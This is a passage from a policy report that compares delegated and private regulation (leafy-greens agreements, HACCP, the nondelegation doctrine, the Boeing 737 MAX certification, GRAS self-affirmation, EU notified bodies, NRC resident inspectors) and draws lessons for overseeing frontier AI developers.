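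Western Growers, a trade association, has usually led the drafting of new rules. A technical committee reviews its draft and makes a recommendation to the agreement's board (Perishable News' *Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement Adopts Significant Changes To Metrics*). The board, made up mostly of shippers, votes in public. Formally, it advises California's agriculture secretary, who appoints its members and can overrule them. An accepted rule binds every company that has signed the agreement.

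This is much faster than the other two procedures. In 2018 romaine lettuce caused two large outbreaks, and investigators suspected contaminated irrigation water. By late March 2019 the industry had spent three months drafting new water rules, and the board accepted them that spring. Farmers now had to treat surface water, such as canal water, if they sprayed it on crops in the 21 days before harvest. The FDA finished its own rule on water for growing produce in May 2024, more than 13 years after Congress had told it to set safety standards for farms. The FDA's rule was harder to write because it covers many more crops and applies whether or not a farmer has signed anything.

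The industry could make rules quickly, but that did not make them strict. The agreement had been in force for 12 years before it required this treatment, and the requirement came only after people had died. Another outbreak from California romaine followed in late 2019. Ward reports in *CA LGMA Updates Food Safety Practices* that the board later approved more than 50 further changes on water and equipment without a dissenting vote. All the voters were in the same business, which made it easy for them to agree.

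People outside that business could only try to persuade the board. After 2006 some growers fenced off fields and cleared vegetation along rivers to keep animals away from crops, which harmed wildlife. The board changed its rules on animals in 2013, partly to reduce this damage, according to Food Safety Magazine. Conservation groups could attend meetings and comment on drafts, but a seat and a vote on the board might have brought the change sooner.

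An industry usually acts this quickly only when one company's failure hurts the others. Shoppers cannot tell whose spinach is safe, so they stop buying all of it. AI developers may have less reason to police one another, because a customer who loses confidence in one company's model can easily switch to a rival's. A disaster serious enough to bring severe regulation on the whole industry would give them a shared interest in doing so, but only after people had been harmed.

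### Firms that write their own plans

Food companies in the United States often have to write some of their own safety rules. The usual method is hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which the food company Pillsbury developed with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s. Testing enough of the finished food to be sure it was safe for astronauts would have used up most of each batch, so they controlled the steps of production instead. The Department of Agriculture now requires HACCP plans at meat and poultry plants, and the FDA requires them for seafood and juice.

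Consider a plant that makes apple juice. In 1996 unpasteurised juice from the company Odwalla made about 70 people ill and killed a child. The FDA later required juice makers to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, and let them choose how. A plant's plan might read as follows:

- **Hazard:** a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, which can arrive on apples that have touched animal droppings.
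- **Critical control point:** the pasteuriser, the last step that can kill the bacteria.
- **Critical limit:** at least 71.1°C for at least six seconds, which FDA guidance accepts for apple juice.
- **Monitoring:** an instrument records the temperature as the juice leaves a heated tube. The pump runs slowly enough for all the juice to spend six seconds inside.
- **Correction:** if the temperature falls to 69°C, a valve sends the juice back for reheating. If the valve sticks, workers hold the batch, reheat or destroy it, and find the fault.
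- **Checking:** staff calibrate the thermometer, and a trained employee reviews the records within a week.

If the raw juice contained 1,000 of these bacteria per litre, the treatment would leave an average of one per 100 litres. No realistic amount of bottle testing would reliably find so few, but a thermometer can show whether the juice got hot enough.

The FDA does not approve a juice maker's HACCP plan in advance, so HACCP is looser than the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, in which an agency must approve a firm's rules. But inspectors can read the plan and the records, and juice made without an adequate plan is illegal to sell.

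### When a plan works better than a fixed rule

Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation, in a 2003 article of that name. A government can tell a firm what equipment to use, what result to achieve or how to plan. They argue that the best choice depends on whether regulators can measure the result and how much the firms differ:

| | Firms are similar | Firms differ widely |
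|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can measure the result** | Require certain equipment or a certain result | Require a certain result |
| **Regulator cannot easily measure the result** | Require certain equipment | Require each firm to plan |

Food factories belong in the bottom right-hand corner because a cannery and a sausage maker face different hazards, and nobody can cheaply check every tin for bacteria. Frontier AI belongs there too, because developers train and protect their models in different ways, and nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The frontier AI frameworks that developers write have much in common with HACCP plans. One difference is that the juice maker's limit is based on decades of microbiology, and any competent laboratory can check it.

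A firm may write an impressive plan and ignore it, or choose limits that it already meets. Coglianese and Lazer expect planning to work better when the firm has its own reasons to prevent the harm, as a juice maker does, and when inspectors know enough to criticise the plan.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that planning helps for a while. Several American states required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, although most did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear found in 2007 that toxic releases fell faster at plants in those states than elsewhere, but the advantage lasted only about six years. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them.

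Regulators can compensate by testing results as well, if the law lets them act on the tests. The Department of Agriculture tested ground beef for *Salmonella* to check whether meat plants' plans worked. When a Texas company, Supreme Beef, failed three rounds of tests, the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The courts stopped the department, and an appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* might have arrived in the meat the company bought, so the tests did not prove its plant was dirty. An AI law that relied on developers' plans would need to specify what the regulator may do when a model fails a test even though its developer has followed the plan.

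### The constitutional limit on private rule-making

American courts restrict how much power the federal government can give to private bodies. The private nondelegation doctrine, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains, rests on the following reasoning:

1. The Constitution gives the power to make federal law to Congress and the power to carry it out to the President. Private parties have neither.
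2. A company that can write binding rules for its competitors may use them for its own profit. This can deprive the competitors of liberty or property without due process of law.
3. A private body that only proposes a rule is not governing anyone, provided that a public agency makes the decision.
4. A private body may therefore help to regulate only if it is subordinate to an agency that has authority over its work and keeps watch on it.

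The first two premises come largely from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on hours and wages that would bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck down the law, calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form". Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), which supplies the other two premises.

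The Supreme Court applied them to telephone subsidies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must pay into a fund that supports services in poor and rural areas. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the payments. Challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It pointed out that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. The company may not make policy, and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of the company's decisions can have the FCC consider it afresh.

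The Court added that the agency's approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". An agency therefore does not have to prove its independence by rejecting a certain share of proposals. This helps a regulator with few experts, which may accept most of what an industry body sends it. But the doctrine also does little to prevent capture, since a captured agency can approve everything and still satisfy the courts. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the doctrine should exist, because the Constitution's text does not forbid giving power to private parties.

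### The horseracing cases

The telephone company's job was mostly to estimate costs. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a harder case. In 2020 Congress empowered this private corporation to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When horse owners objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's judgement. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional for this reason.

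Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules, a power it copied from the SEC's control over FINRA's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both accepted that this fixed the problem with the Authority's rule-making. Horse owners objected that the Authority still wrote the first draft, and that a bad rule could bind them until the FTC changed it. Duncan (2026) answered for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that private drafting had never been the problem, and that the FTC could delay a rule while it considered changes.

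The two courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, demand records, search stables, impose fines and go to court to stop a violation, all without asking the FTC first. In one case, its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten to remove from his trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

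The Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The FTC can reverse a penalty, and the court reasoned that the FTC could also issue a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting.

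In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers. Duncan argued that reviewing a fine at the end comes too late, since by then the Authority has already searched the stable and charged the owner, who may have settled to avoid further trouble. He compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and write tickets that the mayor can later cancel, and said everyone would agree that the club was enforcing the law. He also rejected a permission rule, because Congress had given these powers to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute.

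Duncan's argument is more persuasive on lawsuits, because the statute gives the FTC no role before or after a suit. The Sixth Circuit's reply on fines is reasonable, because the FTC can suspend a penalty during an appeal and decide the whole case again. Parties in both cases and the US government have asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In late 2026 the Court was considering whether to hear the Fifth Circuit case.

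### What a law on AI standards would need

The courts have made it fairly clear that an agency must be able to reject or change a private body's proposed rule because it disagrees with the policy. Checking only that the proposal is consistent with the statute is not enough. The NRC's procedure for the boiler code easily meets this requirement, because the agency chooses each edition and adds its own conditions. A regulation that automatically adopted every future edition would save years, but it would let ASME change the law without the NRC's agreement. HACCP plans raise fewer difficulties because each company writes limits only for itself. The California greens agreement operates under state law, so this federal doctrine does not apply to it.

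Congress could therefore let a body of AI developers and outside experts draft safety standards for frontier models, as long as a federal agency could rewrite them. Until the Supreme Court rules on enforcement, the safe course is to require the body to get the agency's permission before it opens an investigation, imposes a fine or sues.

A delegation can also be challenged over who sits on the board. The horse owners argued that the Authority, as in *Carter Coal*, let people with a financial interest regulate their competitors, but the Fifth Circuit rejected this claim. By law, five of the Authority's nine directors must come from outside the racing industry, and the board is subject to conflict-of-interest rules. A board made up of employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be easier to challenge on this ground.

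Having the government appoint the board can create another legal problem. If Congress creates a corporation to pursue public aims and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors, courts may treat the corporation as part of the government, as they did with Amtrak. Directors with significant power could then count as federal officers, whom the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the horseracing Authority's directors are already federal officers, because their rules bind people until the FTC changes them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because it considers the Authority private. An AI standards body could largely avoid this dispute if its proposals had no legal force until the agency adopted them.

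## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In delegated certification, the regulator lets the maker's staff or a private body decide whether a particular aircraft, food ingredient or implant meets a rule. The delegate's finding either counts as the regulator's own or means the regulator doesn't need to make one. An auditor has less power, because she only reports what she has seen and somebody else decides whether the product may be sold.

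### How the FAA delegates

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* allows the FAA to let a "qualified private person" carry out the tests and inspections for a certificate, and even issue the certificate. The agency can withdraw the delegation at any time, for any reason. It can also reopen a delegate's decision, and must reverse one it finds unreasonable.

The FAA once appointed individual Boeing engineers as its delegates, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it grants to a whole company. The company sets up a unit to act for the FAA, and at first it could choose the unit's members itself. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009.

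Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they answer to the FAA when they do this work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* require the company to give them enough authority to do the job and to make sure that their other duties do not conflict with it. The regulations also limit the unit to the work listed in its FAA-approved manual and allow FAA inspectors to examine its premises and records at any time.

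A new airliner needs three kinds of certificate:

- A **type certificate** approves the design. The unit can check much of the evidence, but the FAA issues the certificate.
- A **production certificate** confirms that the factory can repeatedly build the approved design. The FAA issues this too.
- An **airworthiness certificate** confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The unit can issue it.

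To get a design approved, the manufacturer divides the work into certification plans, such as one for the brakes and another for the flight controls. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will review and which it will leave to the unit. It can also reserve particular findings for itself, and the unit cannot issue an approval until the FAA has made them.

### How MCAS got through

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some steep, fast turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down.

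Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. It therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, and important facts about the software did not reach the officials who needed them:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several members of the ODA unit knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA.
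- In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a member of the unit agreed.
- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The software could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could do so repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
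- Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The training officials agreed because they thought it worked only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more certification plans to Boeing's unit, from 28 of 87 early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The increase was consistent with FAA policy, but the MCAS design had changed that same year.

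The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

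The second crash was also a failure of the FAA's own judgement. After the first, the agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency grounded the aircraft three days after the Ethiopian crash, when most other countries had already done so.

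### What the investigators blamed

The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement in checking it, according to AIN (2019), an aviation news service. It also found signs of "undue pressures" on members of Boeing's unit. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that the documents sent to the agency never assessed MCAS as a complete function.

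The panel was more cautious about delegation itself. The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) takes no position on whether the ODA system is desirable, but raises the question of whether a less bureaucratic version would help engineers at Boeing and the FAA talk to each other. The panel also criticised a rule under which the maker of a modified aircraft need only reassess the parts that a change affects. The FAA had followed this rule correctly, but some of the standards that applied to the MAX dated from the original 737 of 1967, and nobody had to study how all the changes would work together.

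Democratic staff of the House transportation committee were harsher. In their final report, they blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's engineering and secrecy, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). One of the report's main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that unit members had failed to act for the FAA when Boeing's interests were at stake. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the members who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, including in a case about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

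The Transportation Department's inspector general also said that weaknesses in FAA guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)). Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that two years after the crashes, the FAA still did not oversee Boeing's delegates thoroughly and had too few engineers.

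Poor communication and conflicts of interest both contributed. The silence about the 10-second test seems to have resulted from a conflict of interest, because the people who knew about the test were supposed to represent the FAA. But the FAA's own test pilots knew about the 2016 change and their colleagues still missed it, and making the delegates more independent would not have solved that communication problem.

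### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept the ODA system but changed how the system works:

- For any feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the FAA must check the maker's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates the safety findings. Routine tasks are exempt. This provision would have applied to Boeing's four-second assumption.
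- The FAA must approve each new member of a design unit, normally within 30 days, and can remove any member at any time. A company can no longer fill the unit on its own authority.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work can be fined personally. Members must promptly report interference to a designated company office, which investigates and informs the FAA (U.S. Code).
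- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can act without a command from the pilot.

The Act also ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with an ODA (U.S. Code). The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish a member through her salary or her place in the order of layoffs. A personal fine may deter open threats, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer got a small raise because she delayed a project.

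### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead, while the rest of Boeing's ODA remained in force.

They therefore issued the certificate for the MAX that lost part of its fuselage on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out a few minutes after take-off, but nobody died. Factory workers had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and somebody had put it back without its four bolts. No one had recorded the job, and the cabin wall hid the missing bolts from anyone inspecting the finished aircraft, so government certification at the end of production could not make up for the factory's poor records.

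The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap was probably a heavier sanction than the $3.1 million in fines the agency sought for this and other alleged violations (Fortune, 2025).

The accident also interrupted an attempt to give Boeing its powers back. FAA officials had tried to restore them in August 2023, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. The inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria. Problems with new 737s had been increasing, and the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections.

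The next attempt was more careful. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). After eight months the FAA had found production quality comparable in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA (2026)). FAA inspectors are supposed to use the time saved to look for defects earlier in production.

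Having Boeing's unit and the government's inspectors work alternating weeks was a sensible test, because a lenient unit should have produced different results. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. The test also covered only the final check on each aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design problem that even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

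### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The comparison exaggerates the shortage because most of Boeing's engineers do not certify anything, but the company's specialists know its aircraft far better than a visiting official could.

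Defenders also point to the accident record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted in 2019 that airliners worldwide had suffered one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. These figures show that flying can be extremely safe with delegation in place, but they do not prove that delegation makes aircraft safer, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contribute to safety.

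A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures for the MAX. The second finding is a weak defence, because following the procedures did not prevent the crashes. A better one is that most certification work is routine. An FAA engineer who spends her week confirming that a familiar type of seat meets the strength rules has less time for new flight-control software.

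### Food companies that certify their own ingredients

American food law goes further than delegation. Since 1958 a company has needed the FDA's approval for a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress had in mind familiar ingredients such as vinegar and flour. But companies may decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualifies, and they need not tell the FDA.

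A company normally assembles safety data on an ingredient and asks its own employees or a paid panel to assess them. It can then start selling the ingredient. It can also send its reasoning to the FDA, which may reply that it has no questions. In 2013 Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these voluntary notices. In every case, the people who judged the ingredient safe worked for the manufacturer or a consultancy it had hired, or sat on a panel that one of the two had selected.

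These companies chose to notify the agency, but at least 1,000 other substances had entered the food supply without notice by 2011, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026). The FDA cannot reverse a finding it does not know about. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest, and more than 130 went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never evaluated. Two years later the agency concluded that the flour did not qualify as generally recognised as safe.

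The lawyer Duvall (2025) defends the practice in *GRAS Self-Affirmation For Food Ingredients*, arguing that it lets careful companies bring new ingredients to market faster. A federal court upheld the FDA's voluntary system. But a private finding fits the law's wording badly, since experts can hardly have a general opinion about evidence the company keeps to itself.

Kennedy told the FDA in March 2025 to consider ending the practice, but the rule the agency proposed on 10 August 2026 does less than that. Companies would have to notify the FDA of their conclusions, including those on many ingredients already on sale, but could keep selling during the review. Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) points out that a company that failed to notify could still sell the ingredient, although it would face a higher risk of investigation. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, according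 to HHS, the health department. If the FDA makes the rule final, companies will have 18 months from its effective date to comply (National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026)).

The FDA had long argued that mandatory notices would take too many staff to process, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). But even an unread notice has some value, because the agency can find it when people fall ill. An AI law that let developers decide in private that their models were too weak to need a licence would leave the regulator as uninformed as the FDA is without notices.

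### Competing certifiers in Europe

In the European Union, private certification companies called notified bodies approve most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. A national authority designates and supervises each body. The manufacturer can choose any body with the right expertise and pays its fees. The body audits the factory's quality controls and, for the riskiest devices, examines the design. Once it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

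Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone and falsified records before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the company's purchases, which would have shown that it was buying far too little of the approved gel. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures and an informant had sent photographs, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

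The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted approval for saline implants. It found numerous manufacturing faults, and PIP never got approval. The FDA did not uncover the silicone fraud that TÜV Rheinland missed, because it was inspecting a different product and most of the fraud came later. But PIP could not take its application to a more lenient agency.

In Europe it could have tried another certifier. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* pretended to represent the maker of an artificial hip, whose design they had based on implants that had already harmed patients. They found certifiers willing to help them get it approved. A notified body that gains a reputation for refusing certificates may lose customers, while patients and other countries suffer much of the harm from its leniency. Lawmakers would face the same problem if they let AI developers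 choose among licensed verifiers.

The courts were slow to create another incentive. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled, in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. But a French appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

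Since 2021, new EU rules have required an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with sample tests, and stricter supervision of the notified bodies. Fewer bodies qualified, and manufacturers faced long waits. The EU then gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. Stricter standards for certifiers can create a shortage of them, and a regulator may have to choose between leaving old approvals in place and taking useful products off the market.

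### When delegation works

The American drug regulator, the FDA, does not delegate approval decisions. Its statisticians often repeat a company's analysis using the detailed trial results, and its inspectors can visit the hospitals where the trials took place. This work requires many experts, whom the FDA pays partly from fees of more than $4 million per application. The FDA can still make bad decisions, as its approval of aducanumab suggests, but the public knows that the FDA made them.

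| | Who makes the finding | Who chooses that person or body | What the regulator sees before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, under an ODA | Company employees acting for the FAA | Company, with FAA approval since 2022 | Findings it reserves, and any records it asks for |
| US food ingredients | Company or its paid experts | Company | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| EU medical devices | Private certifier | Company, from a list of designated bodies | Usually little, since the certifier holds the file |
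| US drugs | FDA staff | FDA | Detailed trial results |

Delegation has worked best for familiar tasks with a clear standard, such as final inspection of a 787, where the regulator could do the work itself and compare results. MCAS was new, and the FAA delegated most of the remaining work before its engineers understood what the software could do. A regulator therefore has to examine anything new itself before deciding what to delegate.

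Delegates also need protection from their employer, which the 2020 Act only partly provides. Boeing still sets its unit members' salaries. Moving the work to an outside company does not remove the pressure if the manufacturer can choose another certifier next time. The regulator could solve this by assigning the certifier and collecting the fee from the manufacturer.

The regulator's ability to take back one task without shutting down the whole industry also matters. The FAA could issue Boeing's airworthiness certificates itself for years because it had inspectors who knew how. An AI regulator with no one able to test a frontier model could not credibly threaten to withdraw a developer's delegated powers.

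Finally, a finding is reliable only if the description of the product behind it is accurate. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the FAA's engineers had assessed it, and PIP's certificate described a gel that most of its implants did not contain. AI developers also change their models after testing them, by training them further or connecting them to new tools. A delegate's approval should therefore apply only to the version they tested, and the developer should have to tell the regulator about any later change that could make the model more dangerous.

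## Audit and inspection rights

A certificate or safety plan is useful only if somebody checks that the company is doing what it describes. An auditor's findings depend on the powers a law or contract gives her, and one missing power can make the others ineffective. For example, TÜV Rheinland could enter the PIP implant factory but never looked at its purchase records.

### The parts of an audit right

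For each part of an audit right, the table compares government inspection of American reactors and drug factories with the audits that food companies commonly buy from private firms.

| | Reactors (NRC) | Drug factories (FDA) | Private food audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Anywhere an employee may go | At reasonable times, but abroad only with the company's consent | Wherever the company agrees |
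| **Records** | All that relate to the licence | Production and test records | What the company shows |
| **Testing** | Inspectors mostly watch the plant's own tests | Inspectors may take samples | Rare |
| **Interviews** | In private, with any worker | With staff, during the visit | With staff the company provides |
| **Frequency** | Daily | Often years apart | Usually once a year |
| **Notice** | None | Usually none in the US, often weeks abroad | Usually weeks |
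| **Who selects the auditor** | NRC | FDA | The company |
| **Who pays** | Mostly plant owners, through fees | Taxpayers and industry fees | The company |
| **Who sees the report** | The public | The company, though warning letters are public | The company and customers it chooses to show |
| **After a bad finding** | Fine, order or shutdown | Warning letter, court action or import ban | Lower score, perhaps lost customers |

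An unannounced inspection achieves little if the auditor can read only the documents that managers provide, and a thorough report changes nothing if the company can ignore it. Having the company pay the auditor is most harmful when the company also chooses the auditor. Nuclear plant owners fund most of the NRC's budget, but they cannot choose a more lenient inspector.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

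According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the agency first posted inspectors at nuclear plants as a trial in 1974 and launched a full programme in 1978. It wanted inspectors who knew each plant well, could check the operator's claims for themselves and would be nearby in an emergency. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. In May, Davis (1979), the NRC's acting head of inspection, asked the commissioners in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* to require on-site offices and immediate access for inspectors.

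NRC's *Inspections* (2014) requires a nuclear plant to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Once inspectors have met the security and radiation safety requirements, they get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

NRC's *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* (2026) also allows inspectors to talk to workers in private. A worker who suspects a violation affecting her exposure to radiation can request an inspection in writing and ask the NRC to keep her name from the company. A representative authorised by the workers can accompany inspectors when they examine physical working conditions. Unlike the safety representatives that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, this representative cannot prosecute.

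On an ordinary day, resident inspectors read the control room's logbooks, watch operators test pumps and valves, and check whether the plant has fixed earlier faults. They are generalists, so specialists from the NRC's regional offices inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. The residents' findings go into public quarterly reports.

The United States had 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors in January 2026 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and in late 2022 it had about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. It used to post more, under a policy in force from 1988 that assigned each site one more inspector than it had reactors (NRC, 1999). The agency then dropped the extra inspector, which contributed to its regional offices' difficulty in completing required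 inspections in 2002. Recruitment is still a problem, and Aird (2026) counts seven resident offices that fell below 90 percent of full staffing in 2025, although this was an improvement on previous years.

Congress feared that frequent contact with plant employees would cost resident inspectors their objectivity, according to an early NRC report. To guard against this, the NRC discourages residents from socialising with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and limits how long they can stay at one plant. In September 2025 the commissioners decided to raise that limit from seven years to ten, for reasons unrelated to objectivity. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, records that they did so because the posts were hard to fill. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because the old limit forced inspectors to move house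 at least every seven years.

Even on-site inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressurised water. The damage had built up over several years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the site. The plant's records and photographs contained signs of the leak, but neither the company nor the NRC properly followed them up.

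### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC is now reducing its routine inspections. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, combined with changes to security inspections, cut inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A typical site with two reactors had been getting 2,012 hours a year, so it would get roughly 1,250. The two resident inspectors will stay, but teams from the regional offices will be smaller or come less often, and the NRC will do some inspections remotely. By 2028 plant owners will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, and the agency will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

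The case for the cut relies on a long improvement in safety. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) finds that events which could have led to reactor damage became about 60 percent less frequent over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. An NRC official quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning now turned up few problems. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that plants had missed, though the employee did not expect the cut to cause a major accident.

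These trends are good evidence that the plants have become safer, but they come from years of fuller inspection and cannot show what will happen with less. The NRC has also decided to record fewer findings of very low significance, so a future fall in recorded findings will be harder to interpret, and the agency may be slower to notice a plant that is gradually getting worse.

### Drug factories at home and abroad

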